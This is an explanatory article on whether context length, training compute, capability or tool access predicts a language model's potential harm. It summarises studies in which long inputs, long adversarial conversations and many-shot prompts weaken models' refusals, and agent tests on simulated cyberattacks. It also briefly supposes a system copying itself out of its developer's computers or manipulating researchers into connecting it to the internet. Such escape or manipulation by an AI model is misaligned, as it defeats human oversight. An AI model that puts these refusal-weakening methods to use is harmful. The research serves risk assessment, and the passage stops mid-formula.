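# What determines the potential harm from a language model: context length, training scale, capability or tool access

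## What do context length, training scale, capability and tool access measure?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a large body of text and writes replies to what a user types. When developers announce a new model, they usually report how much text it can take in at once, how large its training was, how it scored on tests, and which tools it can operate, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has a context window of up to 128,000 tokens and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens of text using 3.8 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. It also gives a score of 73.8 on a test of competition mathematics and two scores for using tools. Newer models have since overtaken Llama 3.1 405B, but few developers publish such a complete set of figures.

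Context length is how much text the model can work on at one time. Training scale describes what went into making it, test scores describe what it can do, and the list of tools shows what its operator might connect it to. The announcement doesn't include a figure for how dangerous the model is. People use each of these four as a stand-in for danger, and they often disagree because they are looking at different ones.

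### Potential harm, and what it is a property of

In safety engineering, the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies this standard to AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the same two quantities. Kaplan and Garrick, writing on risk analysis in 1981, began with a scenario, meaning a description of what can happen, and then added probability and severity.

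Potential harm is the likelihood and severity of damage under stated conditions: who uses the model, for what purpose, and with which tools and safeguards (measures such as trained refusals, filters or restricted permissions). Without such conditions, the question "How likely is Llama 3.1 to cause damage?" has no answer. A more specific question has an answer, even if nobody knows it, such as how likely someone with no training in chemistry is to make a toxic gas using Llama 3.1 with web search, and how many people the gas would injure.

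Those conditions include much more than the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines a model as its source code and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and calls everything beyond that the system. It also notes that the field has no agreed line between the two. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, defines the system as the model, the standing instructions and other prompts that an operator places around the user's words, and any database from which software fetches passages for the model to read.

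Sharkey and colleagues chose to consider the whole system rather than the model alone because a model can gain a dangerous ability without any change to its weights. For example, a model with no skill at breaking into computers can use a piece of attack software once its operator pastes the manual into the system prompt. An inspector who had tested only the model would have passed it, but the system would be unsafe to release.

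### Tokens and the context window

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are on average a little shorter than an English word. On a sample of English, Llama 3's tokens average 3.94 characters each. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at one time, and everything has to fit inside it: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, the results that tools send back, and the reply up to the current word. At 3.94 characters per token, 128,000 tokens come to about half a million characters, roughly the length of a novel. (Llama 3's vocabulary, the list of different tokens it can use, also has 128,000 entries. The two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

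The context window limits how much a model can consider at once. During a long task, software can clear the window, keep a summary and let the model continue. The model's token budget, the total number of tokens it may read and write during one task, can therefore far exceed the window.

Text in the context window can change what a model is able to do without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, a model that fails at a task without examples may succeed when its prompt includes a few worked ones. The new skill lasts only as long as the examples stay in the window.

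### Training data and training compute

During its main training, a model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's weights. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces the finished model. The weights are numbers, also called parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters.

Training data varies in content as well as amount. Meta's mix was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent computer code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. Content directly affects how dangerous a model is, since a developer can remove text about topics such as making illicit drugs. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such filtering but don't expect it to provide a strong guarantee of safety, because a model may work out a dangerous synthesis from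 what it has learned about similar safe ones.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training run takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is a quantity of work. Heim and Koessler warn against confusing it with the speed of a computer, which engineers give in operations per second. A simple rule gives a good estimate of it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) traces the rule to Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to a research group's database of AI models, explains the six. To make a prediction, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations per parameter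 per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, so four more. For Llama 3.1 405B:

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

This agrees with the figure Meta published. Meta trained the model on up to about 16,000 chips, each doing about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate, the total computation would take about 67 days without interruption.

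The rule is rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compares it with a fuller count of the operations in Llama 2, the previous generation of Meta's models, and the fuller count is 1.12 times as high for the smallest model and 1.20 times as high for the largest. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which send each token through only some of their parts, N should include only the parameters that are active for a given token.

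The compute for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which an algorithm rewards good answers, has to be calculated separately. The method in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) takes about ten operations per parameter per token: two for the model to write practice answers, two to run a reference copy over them, and the usual six to adjust the model.

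An error of 20 percent is small compared with the uncertainty about models whose developers don't publish their training compute. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades and expects 90 percent of them to be right within a factor of 3, 10 or about 31, depending on the grade. It gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, as an example of the least precise grade. A published figure of 10^25 operations may be a developer's own count or an outsider's guess from secondhand reports, so it helps to check which.

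Even an exact C doesn't show how many parameters a model has or what kind of text it was trained on. A model with half the parameters and twice the training text has the same C, as does a model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, all of it poetry. A count that stops at the main training run also omits any later computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the main run and from extra computation while the model is answering.

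### Why a large window says little about a large training run

Context windows and training text are both measured in tokens, so they are easy to confuse. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and has a window of 128,000, so its training text would fill the window about 122 million times. The training text affects every answer the model gives, while the contents of the window affect only the current task.

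Developers can also lengthen the context window without adding much training compute. Meta trained the model on passages of about 8,000 tokens for most of its run, then extended the window sixteenfold, to 128,000 tokens, near the end. The extension took six steps and used about 800 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, it required about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, some 5 percent of the total. The true share is higher, because the rule leaves out the part of the work that grows with the square of the passage length.

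The smaller models in the same family also show that models with long context windows can differ in capability. Meta lists the versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as all handling long texts, but they scored 32.8, 46.7 and 51.1 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

### Capability, propensity and access

Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it well. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a capability holds "in specific conditions". For example, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 69.4 when given five sample questions with answers, and 73.0 when given none but reasoning step by step. Test scores therefore depend on the prompting method as well as the model. The tests in Meta's summary table cover general knowledge, code,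 mathematics, reasoning, tool use, long texts and other languages, but none measures the ability to do damage. Judging danger from these scores requires a further inference, such as from skill at writing code to skill at writing code that breaks into a bank.

A model may also be able to do something but seldom do it. Its propensity is how strongly it tends to show one behaviour rather than another it is equally able to show. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, which usually refused requests for harmful content but would produce it when users phrased the request cleverly enough. They point out that propensity is much harder to establish than capability, because it takes a representative sample of all the situations the model might encounter, while a single success is enough to prove capability.

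Access means the tools, data, accounts and networks that a system can use to affect the world. Apollo Research calls these "affordances". Announcements make access easy to confuse with a kind of capability, because "tool use" on a list of features normally means that the developer has trained the model to operate tools. Meta lists tool use for the finished Llama 3.1 405B but not for the raw version that came out of the main training run. Either version can reach the internet only if an operator connects it, typically by building an agent, which is a program that runs the model in a loop where the model chooses an action, carries it out with a tool and reads the result.

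Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, divide access further into a system's resources, its permissions (the authority to use those resources) and its deployment context (the job and surroundings in which it works). An agent connected to a hospital's records might have permission to read them but not to alter them. Two agents with identical tools and permissions can still differ greatly in potential harm if one sorts holiday photographs and the other runs a power station.

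### From training to harm, step by step

The four measures belong to different stages of one process. Sharkey and colleagues trace it backwards from the damage, asking what determined each stage. In forward order, the process is roughly as follows.

1. Laws, company structures and commercial incentives influence what developers decide.
2. Developers decide how to train the model, who will get to use which of its functions, and how well to guard it against theft.
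3. The training run consumes data and computation. What counts is "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it.
4. The model learns, first by adjusting its weights and later from examples and documents in its prompt.
5. Learning leaves the network with an internal structure, the procedures by which it turns input into output. Researchers who could read this structure could predict behaviour in situations that nobody has tested. At the time of the framework they could not do so with any confidence.
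6. The structure gives the system its capabilities and propensities.
7. Access determines which of those capabilities the system can use. It depends on how many people use the system, what software or machinery receives its output, and what guardrails stand in between.
8. The system behaves in some way, in some setting, and the behaviour has effects on the world.

Training scale belongs to the third step, capability to the sixth and access to the seventh. Context length is only part of the fourth step, where it limits how much the system can learn from its prompt.

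The framework is a conceptual analysis. It isn't based on experiments comparing the steps, and it doesn't estimate how much each contributes, so it can show which step a measure belongs to but not how well that measure predicts harm. Later steps can also influence earlier ones. Sharkey and colleagues treat capability and access as independent, but give reasons why they may rise together in very capable systems. Such systems are more attractive to thieves, who would run them without guardrails. The systems might also be able to copy themselves out of their developer's computers or persuade their developers to give them more access.

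### One model in three settings

Because access decides which abilities a system can use, "what can it do?" has more than one correct answer. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three. Absolute capabilities are everything that a system could do given any access whatever. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the access it has. Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further access that it is able to obtain from where it stands. The same model, with the same weights, looks like this in three settings:

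| Setting | Absolute | Contextual | Reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored on a disk and switched off | Conversation, web browsing and everything else it could do with suitable access | None | None |
| Answering in a chat window | The same | Writing replies | Replies, plus whatever it could do with tools that it persuades a user to provide |
| Connected to the internet | The same | Replies and browsing | Both of these, plus whatever the sites and programs it finds online make possible |

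The first column stays the same while the potential harm changes. A copy of the model on a disk harms nobody unless someone loads it. When the model is used in a chat window, a person has to carry out whatever it suggests. When it is connected to other computers, it can act on them itself.

Reachable capabilities are the difficult ones to assess, because they depend on what a system might find or persuade people to give it. A mild example from 2023 is a model that cannot reliably add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web. It can open a calculator page, so the sum is within its reach. An alarming example from the same source is a highly capable system that can communicate only through a terminal and manipulates the researchers using it into connecting it to the internet.

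The separation in the table is less clear in practice. In this framework, a longer or better prompt changes a system's absolute capabilities, but a browser does not. Yet a browser mainly fetches text and adds it to the prompt. If a connected system downloads the manual for a piece of attack software, it ends up with the same capabilities as if an operator had pasted the manual in.

### Three tests for a measure of danger

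A measure of danger should at least give higher scores to systems that can do more harm under the same conditions. A measure can do this well on average and still misrank the two systems someone needs to compare. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for regulators, but they accept that some models trained with a lot of compute may cause little concern and that some trained with little may pose a serious risk.

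It also matters whether a measure tracks a cause of harm or only something that accompanies a cause. Changing only the thing measured shows which it is. Cutting a system's internet connection immediately stops it from browsing, whereas the number of operations in a finished training run affects people only through the abilities the run produced. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a more distant one. A proxy can be a useful warning for years, but it fails when its link to the cause weakens, as training compute's does when better algorithms produce the same ability with less computation.

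Finally, the figure has to be available before release, while there is still time to act on it. By this criterion, the order nearly reverses. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. Heim and Koessler consider capability tests and direct risk estimates better proxies than compute, but much harder to obtain and available too late to serve as a first filter. Results from pre-release tests also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

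Tool access is the hardest of the four to know before release, because other people add much of it afterward. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B's weights for anyone to download, and whoever has the hardware to run them can connect the model to tools Meta did not choose.

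## Does a larger context window make a model more dangerous?

A larger context window can add to the harm a model does, mainly in tasks that involve a lot of text. Window size is the easiest of the four factors to look up, because developers list it with the price, but it is a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous. Most leading models now have windows of about the same size, and some models become unreliable long before the window is full.

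### From 4,000 tokens to a million

According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical context window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and by April 2024 some models could take in a million or more. The largest windows have grown little since, but more models have reached that size. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, takes 200,000 tokens, while Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, takes a million.

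The table shows the context windows available in November 2026 and the price of a million input tokens. Price is a crude sign of how powerful the developer thinks the model is. The figures for Google's models come from AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells add-ons for chat services. The others come from Anthropic's *Models overview*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and xAI's *grok-4.6*.

| Model | Developer | Context window (tokens) | Price per million input tokens |
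|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 | $8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 1,000,000 | from $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,050,000 | $10 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1,048,576 | $3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | about 1,000,000 | $0.30 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 500,000 | $2 |

The context windows differ by a factor of about two and the prices by a factor of a hundred. OpenAI and xAI charge double for very long inputs. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input, which leaves 128,000 for its answer.

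The same model's context window can also vary with who sells it and to whom. For Google's Gemini app, AI Toolbox lists 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest paid plan and a million on more expensive ones. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of 200,000 tokens on Microsoft's Foundry, a fifth of its size elsewhere. Android Authority covered complaints from Gemini users whose chats lost track of earlier messages, and criticised Google for not explaining the difference between the model's window and the one available in chats.

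### How much of the window works

A service with a million-token window accepts up to a million tokens, but how well the model uses them depends on the task. Looking up a passage is among the easier tasks, and Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval above 99 percent for Gemini's million-token window. MRCR v2 is a harder test, in which a model has to pick out a particular item from several similar ones in a long conversation. Anthropic's *Kontextfenster mit 1 Mio. Tokens ist jetzt für Opus 4.6 und Sonnet* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 78.3 percent and calls it the highest of any leading model at that length. Both figures come from companies describing their own products.

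Agents have an even harder job, since they must keep track of their instructions while choosing and using tools. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents with simulated tools on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks such as fraud and disinformation, with harmless tasks for comparison. The researchers chose the easiest versions of the tasks, which came with step-by-step instructions and which every model could complete under normal conditions. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding. The results below are for random tokens placed after the instructions.

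| Model | Declared window | Success on harmless tasks | Refusal of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1,000,000 | Fell from 80 to 40 percent | Rose from about 5 to about 40 percent |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2,000,000 | Fell steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and to zero at 200,000 | Fell from about 80 percent |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried | Stayed very high |
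| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Fell by about 10 percentage points | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the limit of the window |

Grok 4 Fast had the largest context window of the four models, but its performance collapsed when only a twentieth of the window was in use. Performance fell only slightly for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the smallest window. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that developers train models mostly on short texts, so a very long task is unlike anything in the training data.

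Padding with random tokens is a severe test. GPT-4.1-nano did better when the padding was fiction or Wikipedia articles and worst when it was a list of other tasks, which the model could mistake for its own. GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast could also handle more padding when it came before the instructions. The experiment shows that a model's advertised context window can be ten or more times its usable one. All four models date from 2025, so the results don't show where the million-token models of late 2026 begin to fail.

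### Working on more material at once

Within its usable length, a larger context window lets a model compare material that it would otherwise have to read separately. Anthropic gives the examples of an entire codebase, thousands of pages of contracts and the complete record of a long-running agent. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* adds that one request can include up to 600 images or PDF pages.

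The same convenience would help a criminal. A security flaw may come from how two files in a program interact, and a model that can fit only one of them in its window could miss it. Someone who had stolen a company's archive could ask one question about all of it. These are inferences from legitimate uses. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give people the same model with a small window and a large one, set them the same harmful task in a simulation, and compare the results.

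A model with a small context window can still work on a large archive, because software can clear the window and keep summaries as the task goes on. This loses some information. One of Anthropic's customers described how "details vanish" when software condenses the record of an agent that has used more than 100,000 tokens searching logs and source code. But Anthropic says its model Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens with the help of its own notes. A larger window therefore makes some work on large archives faster and more accurate, but that work is seldom impossible with a smaller one.

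### Learning from supplied documents

A model can also gain an ability from the text in its context window that it did not gain in training. This is called in-context learning, and the size of the window limits how much material the model can learn from. A window of 4,000 tokens holds only about 3,000 words, while a window of a million tokens holds about 750,000, which AI Toolbox equates to a 1,500-page book. A user can now supply a complete technical manual along with hundreds of worked examples.

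Anthropic measured how much extra examples help on a range of harmless tasks, using its model Claude 2.0. Performance improved according to a power law, a relationship of this general form:

error ∝ n^(−a)

Here n is the number of examples and a is a constant that depends on the task. Each doubling of n reduces the error by the same proportion. If a were 0.3 (an illustrative value), each doubling would cut the error by 19 percent. A larger window therefore keeps reducing the error by fitting more examples, but each further cut of the same proportion takes twice as many additional examples as the last, and so about twice as much of the window.

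A larger context window makes filtering the training text a weaker safeguard, because a user can paste the removed material back in. How much harm follows depends on what the user already has. Someone with complete instructions for making a poison already has most of what he needs, and the model can only explain the instructions, correct them or adapt them to his equipment. The risk is greater when the documents are harmless or easy to obtain but hard to use, as in Sharkey and colleagues' example of the attack-software manual.

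Anthropic also found that larger models tend to learn better from their prompts, at least on some tasks. Two models with context windows of the same size can learn different skills from the same manual. The tasks in Anthropic's comparison were harmless, so the results support the mechanism but don't measure how much it improves dangerous abilities.

### Refusals in long inputs

A longer input can also affect whether a model refuses a request, but many tests of trained refusals use a single short question.

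*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 longer cases. Annotators collected web documents, averaging 5,424 words, on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and racial bias. For each document they wrote three instructions that might draw an unsafe answer, and the team kept the one that seemed most likely to succeed. Each model received the instruction in three ways: alone, before the document and after it. Three copies of GPT-4o mini together judged whether the answers were safe, and they were right 92 percent of the time on a separate set of 500 cases.

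Every model gave safe answers less often when the document was present. The share of safe answers fell least for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 89.9 to 77.7 percent. It fell from 73.7 to 40.4 percent for GPT-4o and fell most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 74.2 to 13.4 percent, although Llama had the second-best score of the eight open models on short instructions.

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. An instruction alone needed one safe answer to pass, whereas an instruction with a document needed two, one for each order. Suppose documents had no effect, so that GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer in 26.3 percent of cases in either order. Even if no case was unsafe in both orders, only 52.6 percent would fail and 47.4 percent would pass. The actual pass rate was 40.4 percent, so the scoring cannot explain the whole drop. The same is true for ten of the 16 models, including GPT-4o. For the other six, including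 GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the stricter scoring could account for the whole decline.

Lu and colleagues also tested the effects of a document's length and subject separately. In 400 cases, they compared the original document with an unrelated one and with random words, all of the same length. The four models were least safe with the original, relevant document. In another 200 cases, they shortened the document but kept its most relevant paragraphs. GPT-4o's safety rate was much lower with 500 words than with no document, but hardly changed as the text grew to 8,000 words and beyond. The two Llama models kept getting less safe as the text grew.

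For GPT-4o, most of the drop in safety came from a page or so of relevant text, which would have fit easily in a context window of early 2023. Documents in the benchmark average only about 7,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of a million-token window. LongSafety therefore provides only weak evidence about the effect of enlarging a window from 200,000 tokens to a million, though it is good evidence that refusals tested on short questions don't carry over to questions with documents attached.

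An answer that this benchmark counts as unsafe isn't always harmful. Some instructions ask the model to summarise or rewrite bad advice from a document the user supplied. Summaries had one of the lowest safety rates, 25.3 percent, but a summary may tell the user little that they couldn't have read in the document.

Hadeliya and colleagues tested much longer inputs and found that GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks as the padding grew, while Grok 4 Fast refused fewer. It is unclear how far Grok's refusal rate fell from the original 80 percent, because the paper's abstract gives a rate of about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens, while its results section describes a drop by half.

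A lower refusal rate would be alarming if the agent could still do the work. Roughly:

harmful tasks completed = share attempted × success rate when attempting

At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast attempted more harmful tasks but couldn't complete even harmless ones. GPT-4.1-nano attempted fewer harmful tasks, with the share falling from about 95 to 60 percent (a factor of 1.6), and its success rate on harmless tasks halved. Together, these two declines predict a roughly threefold drop in completed harmful tasks, which matches the measured drop. Long inputs therefore reduced the harm done by these two agents, mostly by making them worse at completing tasks. A model that worked well at 200,000 tokens, but whose refusals weakened as Grok 4 Fast's did, would not have that protection.

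Hadeliya and colleagues doubt that all the extra refusals came from safety training, since a confused model may also refuse a task. The services the researchers used to access the models may have added their own filters too. A small share of refusals came only after the agent had started work, when it might already have gathered information or sent requests to external services.

Inputs written to defeat refusals are a separate problem. Anthropic found in 2024 that longer inputs of this kind were more likely to produce harmful answers, although screening them cut their success rate from 61 to 2 percent in one case. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) did not repeat that test, but its results suggest that the weakness is now smaller but remains. Given 64,000 tokens of text, 15 newer models still refused plainly stated harmful requests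 about 95 percent of the time on average, but they refused far less often when the harmful aim was only implied.

### Long conversations

A context window can also fill gradually over a long conversation. Salmani and Lewis (2026) wrote *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* in response to reports of harm, including two suicides, after people had talked to chatbots for weeks or months. They note that these reports don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths.

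The researchers tested three models whose weights anyone can download: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for information about building weapons. A second copy of the model then played a user who kept pursuing the request. An automated classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe. For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every turn and followed all 2,048 paths, repeating this ten times for each model and request. For long conversations, they sampled 2,500 per model and request.

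Between 85 and 100 percent of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61 percent of sixth replies and 15 to 44 percent of fifty-first replies. For every model and request, at least two thirds of the decline had happened by the sixth reply. Six replies of ordinary length fill a few thousand tokens, so most of the decline doesn't need a large context window, although the rest needs a longer conversation.

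Accumulated text may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In Salmani and Lewis's study, the classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe as conversations went on, while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the latest message alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis state that they have not shown accumulated context to be the sole cause. The number of turns, the user's earlier messages and the model's own earlier concessions all increased together. A message that looks harmless to a classifier may still continue a harmful request, and the hostile tone of a conversation may have influenced the classifier's verdict on later replies. A cleaner test would put the same request at the end of an equally long but friendly conversation.

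The study also covers only two requests and three fairly small models, with no human users and no second judge. It shows that many bad results can follow a good one on the first reply, but not how often this happens with other requests or with the larger commercial models that have million-token windows.

### Window size as a measure of danger

Context window size is a poor way to rank models by capability. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, for high-volume jobs such as sorting and extracting text. Haiku's window is as large as that of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic recommends for demanding reasoning and long tasks. It is also twice as large as that of Grok 4.6, a reasoning model that costs up to twenty times as much to use. Price is an imperfect measure of capability, but few people would expect Haiku to be more capable than Grok. Google lists the same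 input limit, 1,048,576 tokens, for the Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite versions of its Gemini 3 models.

Some older models have larger context windows than newer ones. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model of its generation, has a window two and a half times as large as that of GPT-5, OpenAI's later and far more capable flagship. Grok 4 Fast has a window four times as large as that of its successor, Grok 4.6.

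Window size is also a poor guide to how danger changes over time. Million-token windows already existed in April 2024, when Anthropic wrote that it did not think the best models yet posed "truly catastrophic risks". Most leading models of late 2026 have windows of about the same length. A regulator who tracked only window size would have seen almost no change in the most advanced models over those two and a half years, even though their abilities improved greatly.

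The length of the context window has some causal effect on potential harm. Anthropic pointed out that limiting it would be the simplest way to prevent the long-input attacks of 2024 entirely, but preferred other defences because users would lose the benefits of long inputs. The length is also known exactly before release. However, it sets only an upper limit on input. It doesn't determine how much text a user will supply, whether the model can use that text, or what the model will agree to do with it.

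How much that limit matters depends on how much text a particular harm requires. A request for instructions to make a toxic gas takes a few dozen tokens, and the answer perhaps a thousand. Both would have fit in a context window from early 2023, so expanding the window to a million tokens doesn't help a user who asks only for that. A larger window does help someone searching a stolen 1,500-page archive for blackmail material, because a model with a million-token window can read the whole archive at once, provided it still works reliably at that length.

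## Does the amount of text a model processes predict harm?

Two measures of the amount of text relate to harm in nearly opposite ways. A model is more dangerous when a user has to write little before it gives a harmful answer. But an agent gets further through long tasks, such as a simulated attack on a company's network, when a larger token budget lets it read and write more, although switching to a newer model has helped at least as much.

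### How much a user has to write

Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, start from a formula for the risk of a model M:

Risk(M) = Σ P(U) × P(C | U, M) × P(o | C, U, M) × Harm(o)

Here U is a type of user, C is a conversation, o is what the model writes, and Harm(o) is how bad that output is. The formula multiplies the chance of meeting such a user, the chance that this user has that conversation, the chance that the model responds with that output, and the harm. It adds up the results for every combination. Suppose one user in 1,000 wants something harmful, one in ten of those has a particular conversation, and the model complies half the time. One conversation in 20,000 would end in a harmful output.

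Burden and colleagues consider it infeasible to sum over every user, conversation and output, because nobody can list them all. They instead propose measuring how much effort it takes a user to get a harmful output.

Their first measure, conversational length, is the total length of the user's messages, excluding the model's replies. In their harmless example, a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and then "What is its population?", and the model answers that Paris has about 2.2 million people. The two questions contain 53 characters, or 424 bits at eight bits per character. The minimum conversational length is the length of the shortest input that produces a given output. "What is the population of Paris?" has 32 characters, so if the model gave the same answer to that question, the minimum would be at most 256 bits.

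Conversational complexity measures how much information the user has to come up with. A message of a thousand identical letters is long but simple. The theory behind it defines the complexity of a text as the length of the shortest program that would produce it, known as Kolmogorov complexity. No procedure can calculate this for every text, so Burden and colleagues approximate it with a language model, Llama 2, which stands in for a typical user:

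complexity of a message ≈ −log₂(probability of the message, given the conversation so far)

If Llama 2 assigns a message a probability of 1 in 1,024, the message's complexity is 10 bits. A question about population is fairly predictable after an answer about Paris, so it adds few bits. A random string of the same length would add many more. The minimum conversational complexity of an output is the complexity of the simplest conversation that produces it.

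Length and complexity can rank two conversations differently. In two of the paper's invented examples, different inputs lead to the same dangerous answer. One uses unusual characters and is 128 bits long, with a complexity of 134. The other uses everyday words and is 504 bits long, with a complexity of 115. An ordinary user is more likely to think of the second input, even though it takes more typing.

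### Longer conversations and easier targets

Burden and colleagues applied both measures to about 40,000 conversations that Anthropic had collected, in which people tried to get harmful replies from four kinds of model. The researchers compared the fifth of conversations scored as most harmful with the fifth scored as most harmless.

The harmful conversations were somewhat longer and more complex, and more of them were very long. But the two groups overlapped heavily, so the length of a single conversation is a poor predictor of whether it was harmful. Length and complexity also had a linear correlation of 0.949 out of a maximum of 1, so measuring complexity adds little to measuring length in this dataset. The paper concludes that these measures aren't sufficient by themselves, but could help select conversations for closer inspection.

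They also trained a program to predict harm from only the length and complexity of each conversation. The last column of the table gives the chance that it would rate a random harmful conversation as riskier than a random harmless one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Complexity of the simplest harmful one (bits) | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
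| No safety training | 1,401 | 361 | 43.7 | 0.82 |
| Trained to act as if its prompt held guiding instructions | 6,211 | 1,385 | 52.5 | 0.74 |
| Trained with human ratings of its answers | 158 | 3,580 | 56.8 | 0.62 |
| Writes several answers and filters out harmful ones | 22 | 2,467 | 73.5 | 0.46 |

The predictions worked best for the model with no safety training and were much weaker for the one trained with human ratings, a method developers of commercial chatbots commonly use. The last row is too uncertain to interpret because it includes only 22 harmful conversations.

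Harmful conversations in the dataset tend to be longer, which may reflect how hard people worked to get past a model's refusals. When comparing models, the relevant length is the shortest request that gets harmful output. A model is more dangerous if a short request is enough, because misusing it takes less effort.

The fourth column of the table fits this explanation, since the simplest successful attempt was more complex for every model with a safeguard than for the model without one. Sample size could explain part of this pattern, because the simplest of 22 conversations will tend to be more complex than the simplest of 1,401. But it can't explain the second row, where the model had over four times as many harmful conversations as the model without a safeguard, yet its simplest was still more complex.

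Burden and colleagues turn the minimum into an estimate of risk by halving the weight of a conversation for each extra bit of complexity:

Risk ≈ 2^(−minimum complexity) × Harm

If the harm were equal, the model in the first row would be nearly a billion times as risky as the one in the last, which isn't believable. The calculation assumes that users become half as likely to write a message with each added bit, but the authors acknowledge that people who want to defeat a safeguard may write complex messages on purpose. The harm also wasn't equal, since the simplest harmful exchange with the unprotected model was a four-word request for sexual talk, which is much less serious than help with a weapon. A low minimum shows only that some harmful output is easy to get. To compare models fairly, researchers would have to find the minimum for the same serious harm in each.

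### How an agent works beyond its window

The two questions about Paris take about a dozen tokens. An agent exploring a computer network has to read the output of every command it runs, and can process 100 million tokens on one task, a hundred times what a million-token context window holds.

The agent can continue because software replaces older parts of its record with summaries. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model write a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. This threshold, about 65 percent of the smallest context window among the tested models, left room for the next steps.

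Files that the agent has created, including any notes, also stay on the computer, where it can open them again later.

McFadyen and colleagues count all of a model's input, reasoning and output toward its token budget. An agent processes its current record again at every step, so the same passage can count many times. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the record starts as a 10,000-token summary and grows by 1,000 tokens per step. After 120 steps it reaches 130,000 tokens. At an average of 70,000 tokens per step, the model processes about 8.4 million tokens before the next summary. A budget of 100 million tokens covers about twelve such rounds, which contain only about 1.4 million tokens of new text. A model with a 200,000-token window can therefore use up a budget 500 times that size.

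### Simulated attacks with 10 and 100 million tokens

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how far agents get through simulated cyberattacks. Its March 2026 paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two "cyber ranges", which are practice networks built for the test. One involves a 32-step attack on a company network, and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

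Performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. For the 32-step range, that means roughly:

average steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

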